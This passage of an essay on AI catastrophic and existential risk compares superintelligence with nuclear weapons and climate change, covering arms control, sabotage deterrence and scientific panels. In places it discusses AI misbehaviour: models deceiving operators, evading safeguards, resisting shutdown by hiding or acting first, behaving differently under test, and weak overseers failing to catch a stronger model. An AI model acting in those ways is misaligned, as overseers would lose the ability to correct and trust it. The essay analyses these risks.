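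Aligned systems might refuse to help with such a recipe, but Nielsen replies that armies and open-source groups will want systems with fewer limits, and that people with a copy of a model can remove its safeguards cheaply. He adds that alignment research brings the danger closer by making AI more commercially attractive. His example is training with human feedback, which made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed and helped start the current race.

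A reasonable reply is that defenders will have superintelligence too, and that institutions have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared. Nielsen accepts that institutions have done this thousands of times, but it works only when problems arrive slowly enough for people to respond, and some weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. AI safety research cannot settle in advance whether a recipe for ruin exists, because that is a fact about nature. His claim that alignment work has probably made extinction more likely is weaker, because it assumes that companies without those methods would have held back, and he says he hopes to be wrong.

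His argument mainly supports the claim that the risk is catastrophic. Killing 90 percent of humanity would leave some 800 million people, and the weapon wouldn't stop them from rebuilding. The risk becomes existential if the weapon kills everyone, or if one group uses superintelligence to make its rule permanent.

### Losing control gradually

All these routes involve a crisis, but people could also lose control without one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption, which weaken society until an otherwise manageable shock causes an irreversible collapse. None of these harms would be existential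 alone, so experts who assess them one at a time could miss the danger. But the argument holds only if the damage accumulates faster than societies can repair it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if every AI system did as it was told. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Employers needed workers, and rulers needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people some power to bargain or refuse. If AI did the work, funded the state and staffed the army, they would lose that power. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial example, since they can often ignore their citizens.

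Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that kept human managers might lose to one that didn't, and a government that regulated both might fall behind its neighbors. Losses in one area would also spread to others, since people who no longer earn money have less influence over politics, which sets the rules for the economy.

People would still own the machines and have the vote. These are real protections against losing control, but they depend on courts, police and officials to enforce them, and AI might take over those jobs too. The protections would be strongest early on, when the danger would be hardest to see. Citizens might also use trustworthy AI to understand what was happening and organize against it, so decline isn't inevitable. Even a society that relies on AI for nearly everything has not lost control for good if it can still replace the AI.

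### When the risk is existential and when it is catastrophic

The argument that AI could cause a global catastrophe needs fairly few assumptions. AI has to give some system or group of people the means to cause enormous harm, and the response has to come too late to prevent it. That could happen without superintelligence, an intelligence explosion or a machine that seeks power. If survivors can then regain control and rebuild, the risk stays in the catastrophic category, however many people have died.

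Superintelligence counts as an existential risk only if it could do harm from which humanity could never recover. Recovery would be impossible if everyone died, or if a system, or the people who commanded it, gained a lasting advantage over all opponents, no longer needed anyone else's cooperation, and used that position to keep the rest of humanity out of power permanently. People could also lose power gradually, without being defeated, by giving up their last means of taking decisions back. An intelligence explosion would make a lasting advantage more likely, but slow progress could produce one too. Rival systems that keep one another in check, or machines that still depend on human workers, would make one less likely.

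## Comparing superintelligence with nuclear weapons

Most people who compare superintelligence with another hazard choose nuclear war, as in the 2023 statement on AI risk. The comparison matters for policy as well as ranking, because governments have spent eighty years trying to control nuclear weapons, with mixed success, and many proposals for controlling AI copy measures they tried.

### Deaths from the bombs and from famine

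Blast, heat and radiation would kill people in and around the targets within days or weeks. Soot from burning cities could also cause a nuclear winter. Any soot that reached the stratosphere could stay there for years, because it would be above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air.

In *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated how soot from a nuclear war would affect crops, livestock and fisheries. They modeled six wars, five between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia. They measured soot in teragrams (Tg), each a million metric tons.

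| War | Weapons used | Soot | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 Tg | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 Tg | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 Tg | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 Tg | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
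| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 Tg | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 Tg | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

None of these wars would kill a tenth of humanity directly, but all except the smallest would kill more than that once famine is included. Nuclear war therefore ranks near the top of the scale mostly because of the famine that soot would cause.

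The famine figures assume that international trade stops and that people adapt only in limited ways, such as eating some of the grain they now feed to animals. David Denkenberger, whose color scale for hazards appeared earlier, has long argued that seaweed, cold-hardy crops and food made in factories could keep many more people alive. His argument is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't justify expecting a low death toll, because governments would have to cooperate and factories would have to keep running just after a nuclear war.

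### The dispute about soot

The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is the product of several uncertain numbers:

area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per ton of fuel burned × share of the soot that rises high enough

Small errors in these numbers compound. If each true value were 30 percent lower than its estimate, the soot would fall from 150 Tg to about 25 Tg, and the famine would kill somewhat fewer than 1.4 billion people instead of more than 5 billion.

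In 2018 a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory led by Jon Reisner simulated a war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons, like the smallest war in the table. In their simulation, most of the soot stayed too low to cool the planet for long. Robock and others replied that the group had based its fire on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a crowded South Asian city. Evidence from real fires is mixed. The Hiroshima bomb caused a firestorm, but the Nagasaki bomb did not. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells stayed low in 1991, though Carl Sagan had warned that it would not. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 absorbed sunlight, warmed and rose well into the stratosphere.

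In 2021, the US Congress asked for an independent assessment of the atmospheric effects, apart from fallout, of nuclear wars ranging from small regional exchanges to large ones between major powers (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The resulting study, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage between the explosions and their effects on people. It recommends that federal agencies have different research groups run their models on the same cases and compare the results. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee also wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the whole range of outcomes. The study makes the larger figures in the table less certain, but it doesn't show that they are too high.

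### Why most analysts expect survivors

Even the largest war in the table would leave about a billion people with food, out of the 6.7 billion that Xia and colleagues counted. If that estimate were a hundred times too high, ten million people would remain, far more than the 8,000 to 80,000 at which Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not. Some survivors would probably be in Australia and New Zealand, which are far from the likely targets and grow much more food than they eat. RAND also expected survivors in its extinction study.

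These judgments depend on the size of today's arsenals, about 12,000 warheads compared with some 70,000 in the mid-1980s. They also leave largely open whether the survivors could rebuild. But a nuclear war would use up many of the weapons, and the soot would clear within about a decade. Nuclear war is therefore a well-supported example of a global catastrophe but a fairly weak candidate for causing extinction. The evidence that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe at all is much weaker, but if a hostile system won, it would still be there to stop people from recovering.

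### A weapon has no aims of its own

A warhead does nothing until a person or a fault sets it off. To control it, people have to decide who may use it, lock out everyone else, and prevent accidents and false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Unlike that faulty warning system, a misaligned AI system might have a reason to deceive its operators, and it might look for ways around each safeguard they added.

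The two hazards can also combine. In November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that putting AI into nuclear command systems would be "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). An AI system without any aims could still cause a war by giving a false warning that officers trusted too much.

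Nuclear deterrence, as far as it works, depends on each government being able to identify its attacker and retaliate, and on each having cities and people it doesn't want to lose. An AI system with copies in many countries might have nothing comparable that anyone could threaten. If Bostrom is right that most goals give a system a reason to keep running, the threat of shutdown might restrain it, but would also give it a reason to hide or act first. People might also hesitate to shut it down if their hospitals and power grids depended on it. Deterrence is easier to apply to the governments and companies that might build superintelligence.

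### What inspectors can count

Nuclear inspectors work mainly by accounting for material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Making that much takes a large plant with specialized equipment. If someone removes that much, the amount left no longer matches the records.

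This method fails for a trained AI model, which is a file of numbers called weights. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so an audit would find nothing missing. Chips are more like uranium, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones and a data center with a hundred thousand of them is hard to hide. But smugglers have moved chips past American export controls, a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing, and better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of chips. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, still thinks the comparison between nuclear material and computing power is better than many people believe. The comparison is most useful before a dangerous model exists, because running a stolen copy would take far fewer chips than training the model.

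Civilian and military uses are also easier to separate for nuclear technology than for AI. Most reactors run on uranium containing less than 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90 percent, so a treaty can allow one and restrict the other. The same AI model, however, may help one person design a drug and another design a poison. The benefits at stake are also larger for AI, which is useful in almost every kind of work, whereas nuclear power supplies about 9 percent of the world's electricity and many countries manage without it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives this generality as a main reason for not basing AI policy on the nuclear analogy. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, also conclude that the two technologies are too different.

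### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might become hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, traveled to Michigan to discuss the idea with Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's directors. Hans Bethe soon found that Teller's assumptions were wrong, and work on the bomb continued.

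Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a year after the first test. They calculated a safety factor for each temperature:

safety factor = energy the hot air loses as radiation / energy the fusion reactions produce

If the factor is above 1, the air cools faster than the reactions can heat it, and the fire goes out. The report deliberately assumes that nitrogen reacts much more readily than anyone had reason to think. Even so, the lowest value of the factor was about 1.6, at a temperature above 100 billion degrees that no planned bomb could produce in a large enough volume of air. At that temperature another process, in which electrons give up energy to light, would cool the air even faster. The report still recommends further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental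 support.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had said he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had worked with such a probability, because the calculations showed that ignition was impossible.

### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a very advanced AI system. He said it was not enough for companies to feel good about their plans. His own estimate of the probability was more than 90 percent.

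Tegmark had just published *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* with three students. They had AI models of different abilities play four games in which one model tries to oversee another, and used the results to predict what would happen with a wider gap in ability. They measured the gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win about 91 percent of the time, counting a draw as half a win. At that gap, the overseer succeeded 52 percent of the time in a debate, but only 9 to 14 percent of the time in the other three games, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in code.

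These results are a good reason not to rely on a weak model to supervise a much stronger one. But the 90 percent estimate also assumes that developers will allow such a gap, that they will have no other safeguards, and that a failure of oversight will lead to a permanent loss of control.

The physicists could find a limit because they knew which quantities decided the outcome. They had good theories of how hot gas loses energy, and they knew that nuclei can't react more often than they collide. They could therefore assume the worst about what they didn't know and still get a safety factor above 1. No known law relates an AI training method to the goals it produces, so assuming the worst about everything unknown in AI gives a probability of disaster near 100 percent, which sets no useful limit. Unlike air, an AI system may also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

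Even physicists can get such calculations wrong. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert added to the explosion. Tegmark's proposal would still be useful if companies published the assumptions behind their numbers, since outsiders could then see where they disagreed. For now, the numbers would be expert judgments like those in the forecasting surveys.

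### The Baruch Plan

The first serious attempt at international control of nuclear technology went well beyond inspection. In March 1946, a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors alone couldn't prevent countries from turning civilian programs into weapons programs, and proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous activity, beginning with uranium mining. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June. He added that countries that broke the rules should be punished, and that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment.

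The United States offered to destroy its bombs, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, objected to losing its veto, and distrusted the proposed authority because it expected the United States and its allies to hold a majority on it. During the talks, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

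A similar plan for superintelligence would face the same disagreement about who gives up what first. The leading country would want guarantees before it shared its technology, and its rivals would suspect that the rules were meant to preserve its lead. Lawfare describes proposals that still call for joint ownership. Ian Hogarth, chair of Britain's AI safety institute, suggested that a single international laboratory do the research in a highly secure "island", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a similar model based on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A shared laboratory would end the race between its members only if governments could check that nobody was doing the same research elsewhere.

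### An IAEA for AI

The agency that was eventually created, the IAEA, was more modest. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and it opened in 1957, more than a decade after the bombing of Hiroshima. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by a historian of the IAEA, argues that countries create such bodies to claim leadership in a field as well as to reduce danger. The IAEA attracted members partly because countries that accepted inspections could get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

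Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for overseeing AI. Some of its methods may carry over better than others, so Krawec (2026) assesses 24 of the agency's verification tools one at a time in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. For example, inspectors could plausibly use seals, cameras and records of electricity use at data centers, but they would need new methods to check what the chips were doing without seeing a company's secrets.

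Good inspectors can't make governments act on their findings. Lawfare warns that any such agency must allow for the difficulties nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have had in Iran, Syria and Russia. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, yet investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Brundage favors an AI agency in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, but observes that almost everyone trusted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and Iran was bombed anyway. An agency would be most useful to governments that already wanted an agreement but didn't trust each other to keep it.

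### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a country about to build superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks, and if necessary by bombing data centers. Expecting this, no country would make an all-out attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

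"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the great powers already roughly deter each other from seeking dominance through AI, because each could sabotage a rival's project, and it proposes ways to make this deterrence more stable. Governments could agree on which projects would provoke sabotage, start with mild responses, and build data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

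The main difference from nuclear deterrence is timing. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack can still retaliate from its submarines. Under MAIM, a country has to act before its rival builds superintelligence, which might make later sabotage impossible, so it needs to know how close its rival is. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival's progress is very hard to judge, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), that governments could agree on a clear threshold for sabotage or that sabotage would do more than delay a determined rival.

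Hendrycks and his coauthors expect large AI projects to be easy to spy on, since they employ many people and their security is often poor. Spying might reveal a huge new data center, but it would be less likely to reveal a sudden improvement in algorithms, or AI systems speeding up research inside existing buildings. MAIM also gives governments a reason to bomb targets in countries with nuclear weapons, so an attempt to prevent a loss of control could start a nuclear war.

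### International control at the end of 2026

No treaty limits how capable AI systems may become, and no international body has the right to inspect the companies that build them. Several governments began asking for controls closer to those on nuclear weapons in September 2026, when leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The United States and China did not sign. The signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain thresholds of ability.

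Those two countries have moved toward crisis communication instead. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that at a summit in Washington that month they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The White House statement refers to "super intelligence" incidents, but that is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The original hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It helped leaders avoid misunderstandings without limiting any weapons, and an AI channel could do the same. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should make major military decisions involving AI, though Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military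 AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

The Paris Call of November 9, 2026 also included companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By November 23, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), specifically mentions loss of control. Developers promise to disclose known risks, support independent testing where appropriate, and build mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training. They promise this only for operations "within their control", which wouldn't include a stolen copy.

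Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed by November 10. A voluntary declaration can still establish habits of testing and reporting that a later treaty could make compulsory, but it can't reassure a company that its rivals are keeping their promises. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres warned in September that isolated pauses nobody can verify would not solve the problem.

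At a summit in Barbados on November 23, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wants it to include, such as common approaches to testing and help for countries that can't yet do their own testing. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, added that a country buying access to an AI model should be able to cut it off in an emergency. That would protect a small state from a service it had bought, but not from a system running elsewhere. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade the United States and China to take part.

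## Comparing superintelligence with climate change

Governments trying to control AI have borrowed from climate policy as well as from nuclear treaties. In 1988 they set up a scientific panel to report what researchers knew about the climate and how sure they were, and they have recently created similar bodies for AI. Climate change is also a useful comparison for ranking risks, because scientists understand its causes well but still disagree about how bad the worst outcomes could be.

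### Where climate change falls on the scale

On current policies, the world will be about 2.7°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialization, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). If governments kept all their promises, the figure would be 1.9°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projects more warming, with 2.8°C on current policies and 2.6°C if countries deliver their latest pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had lowered the current-policy figure from 3.1 to 2.8°C, but it fell no further in 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), even the lowest path still available peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C, above the 1.5°C limit that countries hoped to meet under the Paris Agreement.

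Climate change is already killing people. Climate Action Tracker lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe last summer among recent climate impacts. The World Health Organization has estimated that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhea and heat. *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), by the economist Daniel Bressler, estimates that changes in temperature would kill 83 million people by 2100 if the world warms by about 4.1°C, and about 9 million if it warms by 2.4°C. The larger number is about a tenth of the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold for a global catastrophe, and the deaths would be spread over eighty years.

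Estimates of economic losses vary even more. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2018 that 3°C of warming would cost about 2 percent of world output, while Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated in 2024 that each additional degree costs about 12 percent. Even Nordhaus's figure comes to more than $2 trillion a year at today's output, about two thousand times the property damage threshold in California's definition of a catastrophe. Climate change therefore ranks much higher by economic losses than by deaths.

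### The case for studying the worst outcomes

These central estimates mostly leave out wars, failed states and simultaneous famines, which are hard to model. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that researchers had neglected such outcomes, especially at 3°C or more. They called for research on four ways warming could kill very large numbers of people: famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease. One of their examples is extreme heat. About 30 million people live where the average annual temperature is above 29°C, and about two billion might by 2070.

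Kemp and his colleagues pointed out that climate change played a part in past mass extinctions, could set off other disasters such as a war between nuclear powers, and could make recovery from an unrelated disaster harder. The last two points apply even if heat alone never comes close to killing a tenth of humanity. The researchers did not claim that human extinction was likely.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie replied that climate researchers already pay too much attention to extreme cases, because many studies of the effects of warming assume emissions that now look implausibly high. Kemp and his colleagues answered that moderate emissions could still cause severe warming if the planet is more sensitive than expected. Both sides have a point, because researchers have often assumed very high emissions while studying a narrow range of effects, such as lower crop yields, and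 have seldom studied how a plausible 3°C of warming might affect trade, migration and war. The upper end of Climate Action Tracker's range makes studies of those wider effects worth doing.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change keeps itself going. For example, as the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. The Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that warms northern Europe, carries salty water north, where the water cools, becomes dense and sinks. Meltwater dilutes the salt, so less water sinks, the current slows, and even less salt arrives.

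In October 2025 a team of about 160 scientists led by Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter published the second *Global Tipping Points Report*. They concluded that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point. The coral threshold in the table comes from their report, and the other figures come from a 2022 review by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues.

| System | Warming at which it tips (range) | Time the change would take (range) |
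|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2°C (1 to 1.5) | About 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8 to 3) | 10,000 years (1,000 to 15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1 to 3) | 2,000 years (500 to 13,000) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2 to 6) | 100 years (50 to 200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4 to 8) | 50 years (15 to 300) |

The Amazon figure assumes warming alone. With deforestation as well, Lenton's team put the threshold at only 1.5 to 2°C.

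These changes are irreversible on human timescales because cooling the planet back to the threshold would not undo them. A shrunken ice sheet has a lower, warmer surface, so it would need a climate colder than the threshold to regrow. The warming is somewhat easier to reverse, but returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing roughly 320 billion tons of carbon dioxide from the air, according to the UNEP summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That is more than five times a year's greenhouse gas emissions, and nobody knows whether removal on that scale is possible.

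However, humanity could recover from an irreversible change to the planet. If all of Greenland's ice melted, the sea would rise by about seven meters and flood many of the world's largest cities, but people would probably have centuries to move. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation could happen within a lifetime and would disrupt farming on several continents, so it is a stronger candidate for a global catastrophe, although the melting of the ice sheets would last much longer. Neither would actively prevent people from rebuilding, whereas a hostile AI system might.

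### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes of climate change could matter more than all the others combined. His argument starts from climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists estimate it from limited data, so they are unsure of both the most likely value and how far the true value could be from it. Allowing for this second uncertainty gives the probability distribution a heavy tail.

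Weitzman then considered how much people would suffer. Losing a tenth of your income hurts more if you are already poor, and in the standard economic model the harm grows without limit as people approach having nothing. To get the expected loss, we divide the possible outcomes into bands of increasing warming, multiply each band's probability *p* by its loss *L*, and add up the results:

expected loss = *p*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub>*L*<sub>3</sub> + …

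The total depends on whether the losses grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Suppose each band covers twice as much warming as the one before and is an eighth as likely. The table shows how much each band adds to the total, with the first band's contribution set to 1.

| Loss compared with the previous band | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | All bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as large | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
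| 8 times as large | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No limit |
| 16 times as large | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | No limit |

In the bottom row, the least likely outcomes contribute the most to expected harm. In Weitzman's model, harm grows exponentially, which is eventually faster than probability falls in any power-law tail, so expected harm is infinite. He called this the dismal theorem because it leaves an ordinary cost-benefit analysis with no finite answer.

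Because real losses are finite, Weitzman capped the loss at the value of civilization and showed that the expected loss keeps growing as the cap rises. The right amount to spend on preventing climate change could then depend mainly on that value, which nobody knows how to measure.

Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. It requires a society that would pay almost anything to avoid even a minute chance of extinction, and no society behaves that way toward asteroids. When he tested extreme cases in his own climate model, a catastrophe occurred only when high climate sensitivity and very steep damages were combined with a failure to cut emissions. If warming proved unexpectedly fast, governments would have decades to respond.

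Better evidence has also made extreme warming look less likely. Weitzman suggested a 1 percent chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 20°C of warming, including slow feedbacks. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from such a doubling, at 2 to 5°C with 90 percent probability. That measure leaves out some of the slow feedbacks, but the IPCC's estimate still makes Weitzman's most extreme figures much harder to defend.

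### Does the theorem apply to AI?

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other hazards that he thought might raise the same problem. But the theorem doesn't apply well to superintelligence. Its heavy tail comes from the statistics of estimating a physical quantity from limited data, and researchers have no comparable measurements of how much harm a superintelligent system would do. The harm also may not form a smooth tail, because a system able to defeat all human opposition might cause either very little harm or nearly the largest harm possible.

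A simpler version of the argument holds without assuming infinite losses. A 50 percent chance of an AI accident that kills a million people would mean 500,000 expected deaths, while a 1 percent chance of extinction would mean 82 million, over 160 times as many. Extinction would cause more expected deaths than the accident unless its probability were below about 1 in 16,000. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is well above that. On most published estimates, the worst case therefore accounts for the most expected deaths, though those estimates are weak evidence.

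Nordhaus's point about changing course is less reassuring for AI, because people might have much less time to respond after learning that a system was dangerous. His other objection applies just as strongly to AI, since anyone who counts all possible future lives will find that a tiny reduction in risk can justify almost any sacrifice. The same argument can also support opposite policies. A halt to AI research would reduce one existential risk but might delay defenses against another, such as an engineered pandemic. Because both choices carry large possible losses, a government can't decide between them on that basis alone.

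### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC expresses uncertainty in two ways. One is likelihood, the probability that something has happened or will happen, and each likelihood term has a fixed probability range.

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
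| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

Confidence is a judgment about how well supported a finding is. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose one of five confidence levels from "very low" to "very high". If they can't estimate a probability, they can give the confidence level alone. In 2021, for example, the IPCC considered it very likely that the Atlantic circulation would weaken this century, but had only medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

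We can apply this to the claim that people will permanently lose control of advanced AI systems by 2100. The evidence is limited, consisting of disputed arguments, experiments, and incidents that people managed to stop. Agreement is also low. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, though it still recommends monitoring the abilities that could lead to one. Other researchers think loss of control is the default outcome. A fair rating would be low confidence, with no likelihood attached.

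Low confidence in the claim doesn't mean high confidence that people will stay in control, because evidence is lacking for both predictions. Likelihood terms alone would also mislead. The concerned group in the 2023 discussions put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25 percent. The IPCC scale would label that "unlikely", though few people would use that word for a one in four chance of such a catastrophe.

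The wording is most useful for rating the parts of an argument separately, because a single probability for the whole argument hides differences in confidence between them. The claim that AI agents sometimes get around restrictions their developers have imposed deserves high confidence, because several companies and outside researchers have documented it. The further claim that a more capable agent would seek permanent power deserves much less confidence.

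### Different causes, speeds and numbers of people responsible

Climate scientists have a theory that made testable predictions long before anyone could check them. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 5 or 6°C, roughly twice the modern best estimate. Scientists have measured the gas continuously in Hawaii since 1958, and air trapped in Antarctic ice extends the record back 800,000 years. Climate scientists can use new data to narrow the range of likely warming, but AI researchers have no comparable theory, so new data helps them less.

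Climate change also builds up gradually. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. The complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). If that continued for five years, task complexity would grow by a factor of about 380 to 33,000. Greater complexity doesn't necessarily mean proportionally greater danger, and the trend may slow. But the harm from a five-year delay in climate policy is fairly predictable, while the harm from an equal delay in AI policy could be anything from negligible to total. Still, tipping points make climate change less gradual than it looks, and AI could also do its damage slowly as smaller harms accumulate.

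Both dangers are externalities, meaning that the people who cause the harm don't pay its full cost. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, and no country can solve climate change alone. According to Desdemona Despair, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tons over the past decade, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. By contrast, only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can build the most advanced AI systems. A government could bring all their leaders together, which makes an agreement easier to negotiate.

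An agreement on AI could also be more fragile. The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes problems whose solution depends on everyone's combined effort from those where it depends on the weakest participant. Climate change is mostly a combined-effort problem, so a country that breaks its promise adds only its own share of the warming. Controlling superintelligence may depend on the weakest participant, because one developer who ignored the rules could cause the whole catastrophe. More developers will probably be able to do so as training becomes cheaper.

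### Scientific panels for AI

The IPCC reviews published research instead of doing its own, and governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line. The approval process is slow, but governments can't easily dismiss the findings afterward. Two bodies now do similar work for AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

The older one, the *International AI Safety Report*, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) drew on more than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. Its writers, unlike the IPCC's, had full control of the text. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

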